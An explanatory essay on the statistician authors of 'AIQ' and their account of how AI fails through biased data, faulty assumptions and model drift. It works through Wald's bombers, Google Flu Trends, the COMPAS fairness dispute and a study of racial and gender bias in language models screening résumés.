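# Nick Polson and James Scott's "AIQ" on algorithmic bias, bad data and the limits of AI

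## What does "AIQ" say AI is, and why does it expect AI to fail?

*AIQ: How People and Machines Are Smarter Together* (St. Martin's Press, 2018) is a popular book about artificial intelligence by two statisticians, Nick Polson and James Scott. The title combines "AI" and "IQ", and a Wall Street Journal reviewer quoted on the publisher's page took the point to be that people need both. Most of the book is a cheerful explanation of how AI works and where its ideas came from. The last chapter, about thirty of some 240 pages, covers how AI fails. The reasons Polson and Scott give for failure follow from how they define AI at the start of the book.

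Polson and Scott are Bayesian statisticians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief to be revised as evidence comes in. Polson, born in England and trained in mathematics at Oxford according to Penguin's *Nick Polson*, is a professor at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Scott was an associate professor at the University of Texas at Austin when the book appeared. The university's *James G. Scott* now lists him as chair of its Department of Statistics and Data Sciences.

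*AIQ* began with questions from Polson and Scott's students, who wanted to know how a self-driving car works or how Alexa understands speech. Scott recalls in *Books and Articles* that most existing writing on AI was too technical, close to science fiction, or pop sociology, which left little for readers who wanted a plain account of how the technology works, "or sometimes doesn't work". While writing the book, the two also came to think that public talk about AI had broken down. Companies were promising that AI would fix health care and sell more widgets, other people were predicting that it would destroy jobs, privacy and democracy, and non-experts could not tell hype from reality. So Polson and Scott set out to teach readers enough of the underlying ideas to judge such claims themselves, using stories instead of equations.

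Each of the seven chapters in *AIQ* ties a modern technique to an older story. The book introduces Netflix's recommendations through the wartime statistician Abraham Wald, and pattern recognition through the astronomer Henrietta Leavitt. Another chapter moves from an eighteenth-century minister's rule for updating beliefs to a lost American submarine, and then to self-driving cars. The chapter on machines and speech opens with Grace Hopper, the naval officer who pioneered programming languages. Isaac Newton's years at the Royal Mint illustrate how to spot anomalies such as fraud, and the chapter on medicine opens with Florence Nightingale's hospital statistics. The last chapter, "The Yankee Clipper", is named after the baseball player Joe DiMaggio and is about assumptions.

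### A chain of algorithms that learns from examples

An algorithm is a set of instructions so explicit that a computer can follow them. Each algorithm does one narrow job, such as sorting a list of numbers. In *The Robots Are Coming, and That's (Mostly) a Good Thing*, an edited excerpt from the book's introduction, Polson and Scott define AI as "a domain-specific illusion of intelligent behavior" that programmers create by chaining many algorithms together. No single algorithm in the chain looks clever. Their example is a person asking a Google Home speaker for the best breakfast tacos in Austin. One algorithm turns the sound wave into a digital signal, another turns the signal into units of sound, and a third groups those into words. A search engine, itself a long chain of algorithms, finds an answer. Two more algorithms put the answer into a sentence and speak it aloud.

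Ordinary software is also made of algorithms, so Polson and Scott add two features to the definition of AI. First, AI algorithms typically deal in probabilities. A program that monitors a credit-card account gives a purchase a probability of fraud, such as 92%, rather than simply labeling it "fraud" or "not fraud". Second, the algorithm learns its rule from past examples, called training data, instead of following one that a programmer wrote. In this case the training data are a great many transactions already labeled "fraudulent" or "not fraudulent", and the algorithm finds whatever distinguishes the two groups. In Chicago Booth's *New book recounts origins, mechanisms of artificial intelligence* (2018), Polson said that people wrote rules for computers to follow in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, whereas computers now get the rules from data. He added that a computer learns that something is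 so, but not how it is so.

Extending the introduction's fraud example shows how such a system can fail. If a bank wrote its own rule to block any foreign purchase above a certain sum, an employee could read the rule and object to it. A learned rule is a summary of old transactions, so it includes whatever is wrong with them, even when the computer's arithmetic is perfect. If the bank's records hold very few customers who travel for work, the model has little data for judging a purchase when one of them buys dinner in Lisbon. If the bank never caught some type of fraud, its records label those thefts "not fraudulent", and the model will learn to approve them.

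If the model is well calibrated, the 92% means that about 92 of a hundred past purchases like this one were fraudulent. Applying that number to tomorrow's purchase also requires assuming that thieves will behave as they did before. The training data cannot prove this, since they all come from the past. So a system of this type has two natural weak points: the examples people feed it and the assumptions they make when they apply its results to new cases.

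Polson said of data in the Chicago Booth interview, "If the input is biased, the output is biased too." The book's index lists the same idea as "bias in, bias out". This is hard to dispute as a rule of thumb, but good data do not guarantee a good result, because the modeller can still assume something false. "Biased" can mean that the records leave out some of the cases, or that they cover every case but measure the wrong thing.

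### The bombers that did not come back

Wald's bombers are the book's best-known example of missing cases. Wald was a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that advised the American military during the Second World War. The navy wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. It had records of where enemy fire had hit the planes, but it could inspect only those that returned.

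Wald's raw figures are lost, so in chapter 1, available online as Macmillan's *The Refugee*, Polson and Scott make up plausible ones and hang them on a real raid. In August 1943 the Allies sent 376 bombers against factories in Schweinfurt and Regensburg, and 60 did not come home. The reconstruction for two kinds of damage looks like this:

| Where fire hit the plane | Returned | Lost (estimate) | Chance of returning |
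|---|---|---|---|
| Fuselage | 105 | 8 | 105 of 113, about 93% |
| Engine | 29 | 31 | 29 of 60, about 48% |

An officer walking along the airfield would see only the planes in the "Returned" column. Among these, planes with holes in the fuselage outnumber planes with engine damage by more than three to one, so the fuselage looks like the place that needs armour. Among the lost planes, engine damage is more common by nearly four to one. The returning planes are an unrepresentative sample, meaning that some kinds of case are missing or rarer than in the population the model will be used on. The navy's population was every plane that would fly into enemy fire, and the sample lacked the planes that mattered most. Inspecting more returning planes would not have helped, because the lost planes would still have been missing.

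Polson and Scott use the numbers to teach conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Statisticians write the chance of A given B as P(A | B), and the order matters:

- P(fuselage damage | plane returned) = 105/316, or about 33%
- P(plane returned | fuselage damage) = 105/113, or about 93%

The navy could calculate the top line from its own records, but it needed the bottom one. The two are easy to confuse, so Polson and Scott give a more familiar example. Nearly every player in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, practises basketball, but almost nobody who practises basketball plays in the NBA.

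Wald's denominator of 113, rather than 316, included eight planes with fuselage hits that had been lost and that nobody could examine. He estimated that number from a model of air combat. He worked out the likely angles of attack, studied how shrapnel spreads from an anti-aircraft shell, talked to engineers, and suggested that the army fire thousands of dummy bullets at a plane and count the hits. Data scientists call this filling-in imputation. It can repair bad data, but the results depend on the modeller's assumptions, and wrong assumptions introduce new errors. Had the model put the lost planes with fuselage damage at 40 instead of 8, the estimated chance of surviving such a hit would have dropped from 93% to 105 in 145, or about 72%, even though the holes in the returning planes were the same.

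Readers who already know this story have probably heard a different version, which the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* recounts. In that version, the military is about to armour the fuselage when Wald stops it and points to the engines. The moral is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only from the cases that made it through some filter. Polson and Scott think this gets both the history and the moral wrong. In their view, the navy knew that the lost planes were missing from its records, and would hardly have needed a team of mathematicians to count bullet holes. It lacked a way to estimate the survival chances without those planes, and Wald invented one. Even in his review of the book, Will Rinehart, a technology policy analyst, retold the story with Wald correcting the planners.

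*AIQ* uses Wald mainly to explain personalised recommendation. Netflix wants to know the chance that a subscriber will like one film given what that person has liked before, but most of its ratings table is empty because most people have not seen most films. In the chapter's toy example, 100 subscribers have seen both *Band of Brothers* and *Saving Private Ryan*. Seventy liked the series, and 56 of those seventy also liked the film, so someone who liked the series has an 80% chance of liking the film. With real subscribers, missing ratings are informative, as the missing bombers were, because a person who has never watched *Fight Club* may not like that sort of film. The bombers also work well as a warning about AI trained on partial data, but that is more a reader's inference than the chapter's intended lesson.

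### Terabytes of data on 329 players

The bomber records lacked the right cases. A data set can also contain a huge amount of material about few cases. In a 2018 interview, BreakerMag's *James Scott Thinks Robots Will Help Us Stop Being So Dumb*, Scott said that a representative of an NBA team had asked him to help find hidden signals of which players would have successful careers. The representative kept stressing that the team had terabytes of data. The data consisted of recorded interviews, psychological profiles, and motion capture from practices and college games, but it covered only 329 players.

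The team wanted to predict how players' careers would turn out, and it had only 329 careers to learn from. Another thousand hours of motion capture would show more about how those players move but add no new careers. It could even make the predictions worse, because with thousands of measurements and so few outcomes, some measurements will match success by luck, and a computer searching for hidden signals will find them. Scott told Jeremy Simon in *The Origins of AI* that the more complicated the equation a statistician wants to fit, the more data it takes. His example was image recognition, where a photograph of a million pixels becomes three million numbers. A few hundred photographs therefore contain a vast quantity of numbers but give a computer very few examples to learn from.

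Scott also complained that the basketball data measured the wrong thing. He told BreakerMag that useful data must record either exactly what you care about or "a very, very close proxy" for it. A proxy is something measured in place of what people care about, as arrest may stand in for crime. Google easily meets this standard because it has enormous records of clicks and advertisers pay it per click. Amazon does too, because it records purchases and earns money when people buy. Interviews and practice sessions are much less direct measures of a professional career, and Scott called the team's data "a really poor proxy for ultimate career success".

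The two faults need different repairs, since more players would add cases but leave the proxy as poor as before, and a better measure of success would still cover only 329 people. Scott's test is a useful addition to Polson's remark about biased input, because the basketball data could be useless without being biased against anyone. But the test leaves open the hard question of how close the proxy must be to the true quantity. Google can answer that from its billing. For something like talent or dangerousness, nobody has the true quantity, so whoever builds the model has to argue that the proxy is close enough.

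### Optimists with a chapter on failure

Polson and Scott nevertheless describe themselves in the introduction as "ultimately optimistic" about AI, and they expect it to bring better jobs, safer workplaces and better health care. They also caution that they are data scientists, "not labor economists, policy experts, or soothsayers". They dismiss the fear of self-aware robots because, they argued, nobody knew how to build a machine with general intelligence, and smart machines were smart only in their own domains. They wrote this in 2018, and the general-purpose language models of the 2020s have since made the claim about single domains out of date.

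Polson and Scott accept that biased machines are a danger. They write that AI will inevitably reflect society's weak spots, and they want smart policy to deal with the results. In the Wald chapter, they add that society cannot rely on machines without human supervision. But they object that critics who warn about machines making important decisions from biased data tend to forget the bias, and sometimes the malice, of the people who made those decisions before. This is a reason to compare machines with those people, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is fair or does better than the person it replaces.

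The final chapter of *AIQ* covers the failures. Judging by the index, they include calculations about DiMaggio and about contraception, two studies of bone drugs and cancer, Google Flu Trends (an attempt to track influenza from web searches), and COMPAS (a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend). Rinehart also lists the Flash Crash, the sudden stock-market plunge of 2010, though the index has no entry for it. Polson and Scott group their cases under three names, "rage to conclude", "model rust" and "bias in, bias out".

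## How can a model fit its data well and still be wrong?

Under the heading "rage to conclude", Polson and Scott discuss two calculations, one about a baseball record and one about contraception. Both start with a sound probability and multiply it by itself many times. This works fairly well for the baseball record but badly for contraception.

### DiMaggio's 56 games

In 1941, Joe DiMaggio got a hit in 56 baseball games in a row. The next-longest streak is 45 games. Scott's lecture notes *Data Science* (2010, later updated) calculate how unlikely DiMaggio's streak was.

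He used the compounding rule, which gives the chance that several events will all happen by multiplying their separate probabilities. The chance of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If there are N events and each has probability P, the chance of getting all of them is P^N. DiMaggio got a hit in about 80% of his games between 1940 and 1942, so Scott treated each game as the flip of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time:

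0.80^56 ≈ 1 in 250,000

This is the chance for one particular stretch of 56 games. A long career contains many such stretches, so the chance of a streak somewhere in it is higher.

The result is very sensitive to P. Pete Rose, another great hitter, got a hit in about 76% of his games in 1978, which gives him about a 1 in 5 million chance of a 56-game streak. For an average major-league player, at 68%, the chance is about 1 in 2.5 billion. Scott also gives DiMaggio's rate more exactly as 78.7%, which lengthens his odds from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 670,000. Rounding his rate up by little more than one percentage point had more than doubled his estimated chance.

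The compounding rule is valid only if the events are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others. Otherwise, the second probability has to take the first event into account:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Scott's example is colour-blindness. About 8% of men are red-green colour-blind, so multiplying 0.08 by 0.08 suggests that both men are colour-blind in 0.64% of pairs of brothers. But a colour-blind man inherited the gene from his mother. If she has normal vision, she has one normal and one faulty copy, and his brother has a 50% chance of getting the faulty one. The right answer is therefore about 0.08 × 0.5, or 4%, roughly six times the first estimate. Scott calls the mother's genes a lurking variable, a third factor that links the two events, and calls the mistake "the fallacy of mistaken compounding".

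The calculation assumes that baseball games are independent, but many fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just succeeded is more likely to succeed again. Scott describes a well-known 1985 study of basketball that found no sign of it. Julius Erving, for example, made 52% of his shots overall and 48% after making three in a row. Two Stanford researchers later reported a hot hand in baseball, but Scott thinks any effect is probably small and independence is at least approximately true. Even a small effect matters over 56 games, though. If a hit in one game raised DiMaggio's chance of a hit in the next from 80% to 82%, the odds of the streak would shorten to about 1 in 69,000. The calculation therefore shows roughly how rare the streak was, but the exact number is unreliable.

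### Ten years on the pill

The contraceptive forecast started from a figure for a whole population, whereas DiMaggio's 80% described one man. Monica, who reviewed *AIQ* on Goodreads, recalls the book's example as a prediction that someone who takes the pill for ten years has a 60% chance of getting pregnant. The example may come from a New York Times chart that gave almost the same number. According to Catholic Culture's *More evidence that you can't trust the Pill*, the chart showed that of every 100 women relying on the pill, 25 would become pregnant within three years, 48 within seven and 61 within ten.

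All three numbers follow from the compounding rule. About 9% of American pill users become pregnant in a year of typical use, which includes forgotten pills. That leaves 91% who do not, so the forecast for ten years is:

1 − 0.91^10 ≈ 61%

The same method produced even worse odds for condoms. A critic in The American Conservative's *The New York Times's Statistical Contraception Failure* pointed out that the chart turned a yearly failure rate of 18% into 86% over ten years. Patheos' *Debunking the NYT's Numbers on Contraception* summarises the critic's objection that this arithmetic suits a fixed risk like a coin flip.

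Daniel Olshansky, another Goodreads reviewer of the book, uses coins to explain why the rule fails for population averages. Suppose 90 people out of 100 have a two-tailed coin and the other ten have a two-headed coin. On any round of flips, 90% of the coins land tails. If you multiply that average across ten rounds, you will expect only about 35% of people to get ten tails in a row. In fact 90% will, because the same people get tails every time.

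Pill users also differ, though less starkly than this. American estimates of the yearly failure rate run from 9% for users in general to 13% for teenagers and 30% or more for some high-risk groups. In an invented population of 1,000 users, 800 rarely miss a pill and have a 2% risk of pregnancy each year, while 200 often miss pills and have a 37% risk. In the first year, 16 of the careful users and 74 of the others become pregnant, for a total of 90 in 1,000, the same 9% that the forecast started with.

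After that the two calculations diverge. The table follows only women who have not yet become pregnant. Women at high risk tend to become pregnant early, so careful women make up a growing share of those who remain.

| Start of year | Careful users left | Other users left | Share who become pregnant that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 784 | 126 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 738 | 32 | 3.4% |
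| 10 | 667 | 3 | 2.2% |

Nobody in this population became any better at taking the pill. The yearly rate fell only because the mix of people changed. Over the full ten years, about 18% of the careful users and 99% of the others become pregnant:

0.8 × (1 − 0.98^10) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.63^10) ≈ 34%

Two populations with the same 9% failure rate in the first year can have ten-year failure rates of 61% and 34%, so even an accurate one-year average isn't enough to determine the ten-year rate. The 34% isn't an estimate for real women, whose risks also change with age and habit.

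This also matters when comparing studies of contraceptives. In *Length of the Observation Period as a Factor Affecting the Contraceptive Failure Rate*, R. G. Potter warns that people often infer too much from the conventional measure, the number of pregnancies per 100 years of use. If researchers followed the invented population for one year, they would report a rate of 9. If they followed it for ten years, they would report about 4.4, and the same pill would look about twice as good. This calculation counts the year in which a woman becomes pregnant as a full year of use.

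The forecast would fail even if the 9% is correct, because its author assumed that everyone faced the average risk. Monica took the example as a warning about models built on the wrong data, but better data would help only if they showed how the risk varied from person to person, or followed the same women for ten years. Scott gives similar advice in his notes, using the risk of a fatal fall. He says you should compound your own risk given how you behave, and the population average may be a poor guide to it.

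### Accurate for most people

The pill's 9% failure rate was a fair summary of one year, but it gave the wrong answer when someone extrapolated it to ten. An average can also mislead without any forecasting. If a model works well for most people and badly for a few, a developer who looks only at its overall accuracy will not notice the problem.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, looked for this problem in commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They first used a dermatologists' scale of skin types to examine IJB-A and Adience, two collections of faces that researchers used as benchmarks for comparing systems. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru then built a new collection, balanced by gender and skin type, and tested three commercial classifiers on it.

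Buolamwini and Gebru found the highest error rates, up to 34.7%, for darker-skinned women. For lighter-skinned men, the highest error rate among the three products was 0.8%.

A benchmark can hide a gap like this. To take invented error rates, suppose a classifier gets 1% of lighter-skinned faces wrong and 20% of darker-skinned ones. On a collection with Adience's mix of skin types, its overall error rate would be 0.862 × 1% + 0.138 × 20%, or about 3.6%, and the company could truthfully advertise 96% accuracy. On a collection split evenly between the two groups, the same software would get 10.5% wrong. A darker-skinned customer could not tell from either overall figure that the software fails one time in five for people like her.

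Adding more faces in the same proportions would not help, because the overall figure would stay at 3.6% and still hide the gap. It helped to break the results down by skin type and gender together, because separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would each have mixed darker-skinned women with people for whom the software worked better.

*Gender Shades* reports error rates for software that companies were selling in the late 2010s, and those rates do not show how large the gaps are in current systems. A customer who wants to know whether a new classifier has the same problem still needs its error rates for each group.

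### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the book's main example of "model rust", went wrong over time, whereas in the earlier cases an average concealed differences between people. From 2008, Google claimed that it could track flu by counting people's searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates flu from reports of doctor visits, and its figures typically arrive about two weeks late. Google could count searches much sooner.

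To build Flu Trends, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that seemed to predict them best. The early results were quite good, and Flu Trends became a favourite success story about big data, as Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting* recounts. But in February 2013, *Nature* reported that it was predicting more than double the CDC's figure for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that it had overestimated in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

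Part of the explanation is spurious correlation, a pattern in past data that does not reflect a lasting link. The engineers had 50 million search terms to match against only 1,152 data points. If one unrelated term in 100,000 followed the flu figures closely by chance, they would have 500 useless terms, more than ten times as many as the model needed. Other terms matched because they were seasonal. Searches about high-school basketball rise in winter, and so does flu. The engineers noticed and removed the basketball terms, but a term that sounded medical and merely followed the season could easily have stayed in.

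The weakness showed in 2009, when swine flu, a new strain, spread outside the usual season and Flu Trends missed it completely. Lazer and colleagues called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". "Model rust" is a slightly misleading name for this part of the failure, because rust suggests something that was once sound. The model had partly learned to detect winter, so it was faulty from the start, but the fault didn't show as long as flu came in winter.

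Google revised the model in 2009, and the overestimates that began in 2011 seem to have a different cause. The most likely cause is model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes after a model is trained. In *Mistaken Analysis* (2014), Lazer blames Google for assuming a constant relationship between flu searches and flu while the search technology and people's use of it were changing. In June 2011, Google said it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it said it was showing possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with an ordinary cold might now follow a suggestion and search for flu treatments. Flu Trends would count that search the same way as before, even though such searches had become weaker evidence of flu. Polson and Scott seem to give a similar explanation, since a Goodreads reviewer named Daniel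 took from the book that Google's search suggestions had changed what people searched for.

People also change their searches without prompting from Google. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* points out that many people looked up swine flu out of curiosity, and the algorithm could not distinguish them from people who were ill. News coverage was the most common explanation for the overestimates of 2012–13 as well. Lazer and colleagues accept that it may have contributed but doubt that a media scare can explain errors that lasted more than two years.

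Their own explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 search terms, so outsiders couldn't rebuild the model and see which ones had gone wrong. Lazer and colleagues used another Google tool to look for searches that rose and fell with the errors. They found searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold, the kinds of search that Google's changes would have encouraged.

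Automated systems can change their own data much faster than this. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which Rinehart lists among the book's cases, the Dow Jones share index fell hundreds of points within minutes and then recovered. Regulators blamed a single $4.1 billion sale of futures contracts that a mutual fund company started with an automated trading program, according to KUNC's *How High Frequency Trading Is Changing Wall Street* (2011).

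Drift alone didn't have to ruin Flu Trends, because Google could have corrected for it. The CDC kept publishing figures, so every week the engineers could see how far off their recent estimates had been. If Flu Trends was too high one week, it was likely to be too high the next, and the size of the error varied with the time of year. A statistician could have used last month's overestimate to adjust this week's number. This adjustment, called recalibration, works even if nobody knows why the model has drifted.

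It is doubtful that Flu Trends was ever worth much on its own. A 2010 study, cited in Bit by Bit, found that it did little better than extending a straight line through the two most recent flu measurements. If those were 2.0% and 2.5%, the next estimate would be 3.0%. This method uses no search data and relies only on the fact that flu levels this week resemble those of a couple of weeks ago. A model's close fit to the official figures is much less impressive when such a crude rule fits them almost as well.

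Lazer and colleagues made a similar comparison for later years, on weeks they had not used to build their models. Flu Trends missed the CDC's figure by an average of 0.486 percentage points. A model that used only older CDC reports and the time of year missed by 0.311. When they combined the two sources and corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors, the average miss fell to 0.232. That was about a quarter lower than the error without search data, so the searches did contain useful information about flu. Google had relied on them to replace the official reports, but they worked much better as a supplement. Google shut Flu Trends down in 2015.

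## Does biased data explain unfair decisions?

Polson and Scott's third heading, "bias in, bias out", is mostly about COMPAS, the program that scores defendants. Judging by the index of *AIQ*, COMPAS appears on three of the topic's five pages. Mayson's law article *Bias In, Bias Out* also uses the phrase as its title and opens with the same program.

Scott explained the idea in a UT Austin podcast, *Can We Build Machines that are Less Biased Than We Are?*, by imagining a machine that learns whom to admit to a nightclub from a million of a bouncer's decisions. If the bouncer goes by people's shoes and the cut of their suits, the machine will too, and if the bouncer is racist, the machine will learn that as well. This is a good description of a hiring program that copies past managers. It fits COMPAS less well, because COMPAS predicts whether the police will arrest someone again and does not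 copy judges. Any bias in COMPAS must have another source, and the best-known dispute about it was only partly about data.

### COMPAS in Broward County

The consulting company Northpointe, now part of Equivant, first developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998, according to The New Atlantis' *Algorithmic Injustice*. Most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software turns the answers into several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

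In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested these scores in Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked whether each person was arrested for a new offence within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The results for Black and white defendants were:

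| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica focused on the defendants in the top two rows, who did not reoffend. COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group, or 45%, and to 349 of the 1,488 white defendants, or 23%. These percentages are false positive rates, the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged as likely to have it. The opposite mistake favoured white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had scored 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

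Northpointe replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups. Statisticians call this predictive parity, which means that a "high risk" label is right equally often in every group. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) were arrested again. ProPublica agreed in its response that the labels were right about 60% of the time for both groups.

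So the two sides divided the same numbers differently. One calculated the chance of a high score given no new arrest, and the other calculated the chance of a new arrest given a high score. These are different probabilities, like the two the navy could have confused in the case of Wald's bombers.

Some critics said that ProPublica should not have counted medium scores. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have been flagged. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious problem. The reporters had mishandled their two-year cut-off, which left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting it lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. If COMPAS's overall error rates stayed the same, its medium and high scores would have been right about 52% of the time instead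 of 61%. Yet the correction barely changed the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The data error therefore does not explain the racial disparity in those rates, which made the story famous.

### Why both sides could be right

A made-up example shows where the disparity comes from. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. These percentages are the groups' base rates, meaning how common reoffending is in each. Suppose also that a tool flags 60% of the people in each group who will reoffend, and that 60% of the people it flags in each group will reoffend.

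| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The tool treats the groups identically by two reasonable standards, yet a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Group A has more reoffenders, so it has more correct flags. If 40% of flags in each group are wrong, group A must also have more wrong flags, and these are spread among fewer harmless people.

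Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this into one equation. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flags that are correct, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the share of reoffenders the tool misses:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, the last two terms come to 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4 for both groups. The first term is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B, which gives false positive rates of 40% and 17%. The formula implies that if base rates differ and flags are equally reliable but imperfect, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same rate of missed reoffenders. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, so Northpointe could not have kept its labels equally reliable and balanced both kinds of error.

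A court could still insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. If the rate must be 17% in both groups, the tool can wrongly flag only about 86 people in group A. If 60% of flags must still be correct, it can flag only about 129 of the 500 reoffenders in that group, and will miss 74% of them, compared with 40% in group B. Someone might instead build a better tool for group A that still catches 300 reoffenders with only 86 wrong flags. A flag would then be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, and a judge would have a reason to take the same flag more seriously for a member of group A.

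Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Among people with a score of 70%, about 70% should reoffend, in each group separately.
- People who will not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

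All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those conditions is nearly met. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge who estimates risks by instinct as much as to a computer. Polson and Scott want critics to compare algorithms with the people they replace. That is sensible, but the comparison needs a measure, and a judge could do better than an algorithm on one measure and worse on another.

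Equal reliability is not a neutral default either, and scores in Broward County were not equally reliable for men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so a high score exaggerated a woman's risk relative to a man's. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

The most important measure depends partly on what happens to people with a high score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives them a longer sentence. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the two groups is then the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the extra time. With Broward's rates and an extra ten months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not. If a high score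 instead brought help in finding work, a false positive would do the defendant little harm, and overlooking someone might be worse.

In the example of groups A and B, the false positive rates were 40% and 17% even though every record was correct. A court could use cleaner data to measure the rates more exactly, but not to decide which of them ought to be equal.

### Arrest records and hospital bills

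Biased data can still make decisions unfair. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but an arrest shows only that the police caught or suspected someone. Suppose 400 people out of 1,000 reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one and 60% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 36% and 24%. A program trained on those records will rate people in the heavily policed neighbourhood as more dangerous, even though people in both neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate.

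Worse, if researchers check the program's predictions against later arrests, the predictions will look right because the same policing that distorted the training data also affects those arrests. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used later arrests to check predictions. ProPublica itself quotes Canadian researchers who suspected that bias in the American justice system might distort the measurement of true reoffending.

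Deleting race from the data does not solve this, as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out in a 2020 *Nature* article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A parole program that ignores ethnicity may still use the number of previous offences, which can reflect decades of biased policing. Developers then have to choose between throwing out most of their data and keeping data they know is biased.

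"Bias in, bias out" is a fair description of this problem, and better records would help. In the two neighbourhoods, they would show that the base rates are the same, so predictions could be equally reliable and have equal error rates in both. But nobody has a list of the crimes that police missed. The gap between 51% and 39% in Broward County could reflect different behaviour, different policing or both, and the arrest records cannot show which.

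A program can also be unfair when its records are accurate, if its designers ask it to predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). By industry estimates, programs of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. The program was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted what each patient's care would cost.

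Black patients in the United States have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on white patients who are equally ill. This makes cost a misleading proxy for illness, though it seems reasonable because sick people usually need more treatment. If one patient with diabetes sees a specialist every month and another with the same disease can't get an appointment, the second patient costs less to treat and gets a lower score. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

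Checking the hospital bills or collecting more of them would not have fixed the problem, because even fully accurate bills would show that hospitals had spent less on Black patients. The fix was to predict something closer to illness. Polson's remark that biased input gives biased output covers this case only if "input" includes the designer's choice of what to predict. Scott's demand for "a very, very close proxy" is more useful here, though cost looked like a close proxy by some measures of accuracy. The researchers could see the flaw only by comparing the actual health of patients with the same score.

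### The same résumé under different names

Polson's remark also implies a prediction about the language models that have appeared since the book. These models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and companies then train them further to give answers that people approve of. According to the UT Austin podcast, American employers are less likely to interview applicants with stereotypically African American names. If a model simply absorbed the habits of the society that wrote its training data, it should prefer white applicants.

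Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked models to decide whether to interview job applicants, and changed the names on otherwise matching résumés to suggest a different race or gender. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Earlier studies had suggested that a short instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks found that the instruction stopped working once they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

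The finished models had therefore reversed the old bias instead of copying or amplifying it. The later rounds of training, in which companies discourage offensive answers, are a plausible cause. But the experiment compared only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible, and newer models may behave differently. It does show that the history of hiring is a poor guide to the direction of a model's bias, because all of these models would have passed a test that looked only for discrimination against Black applicants.

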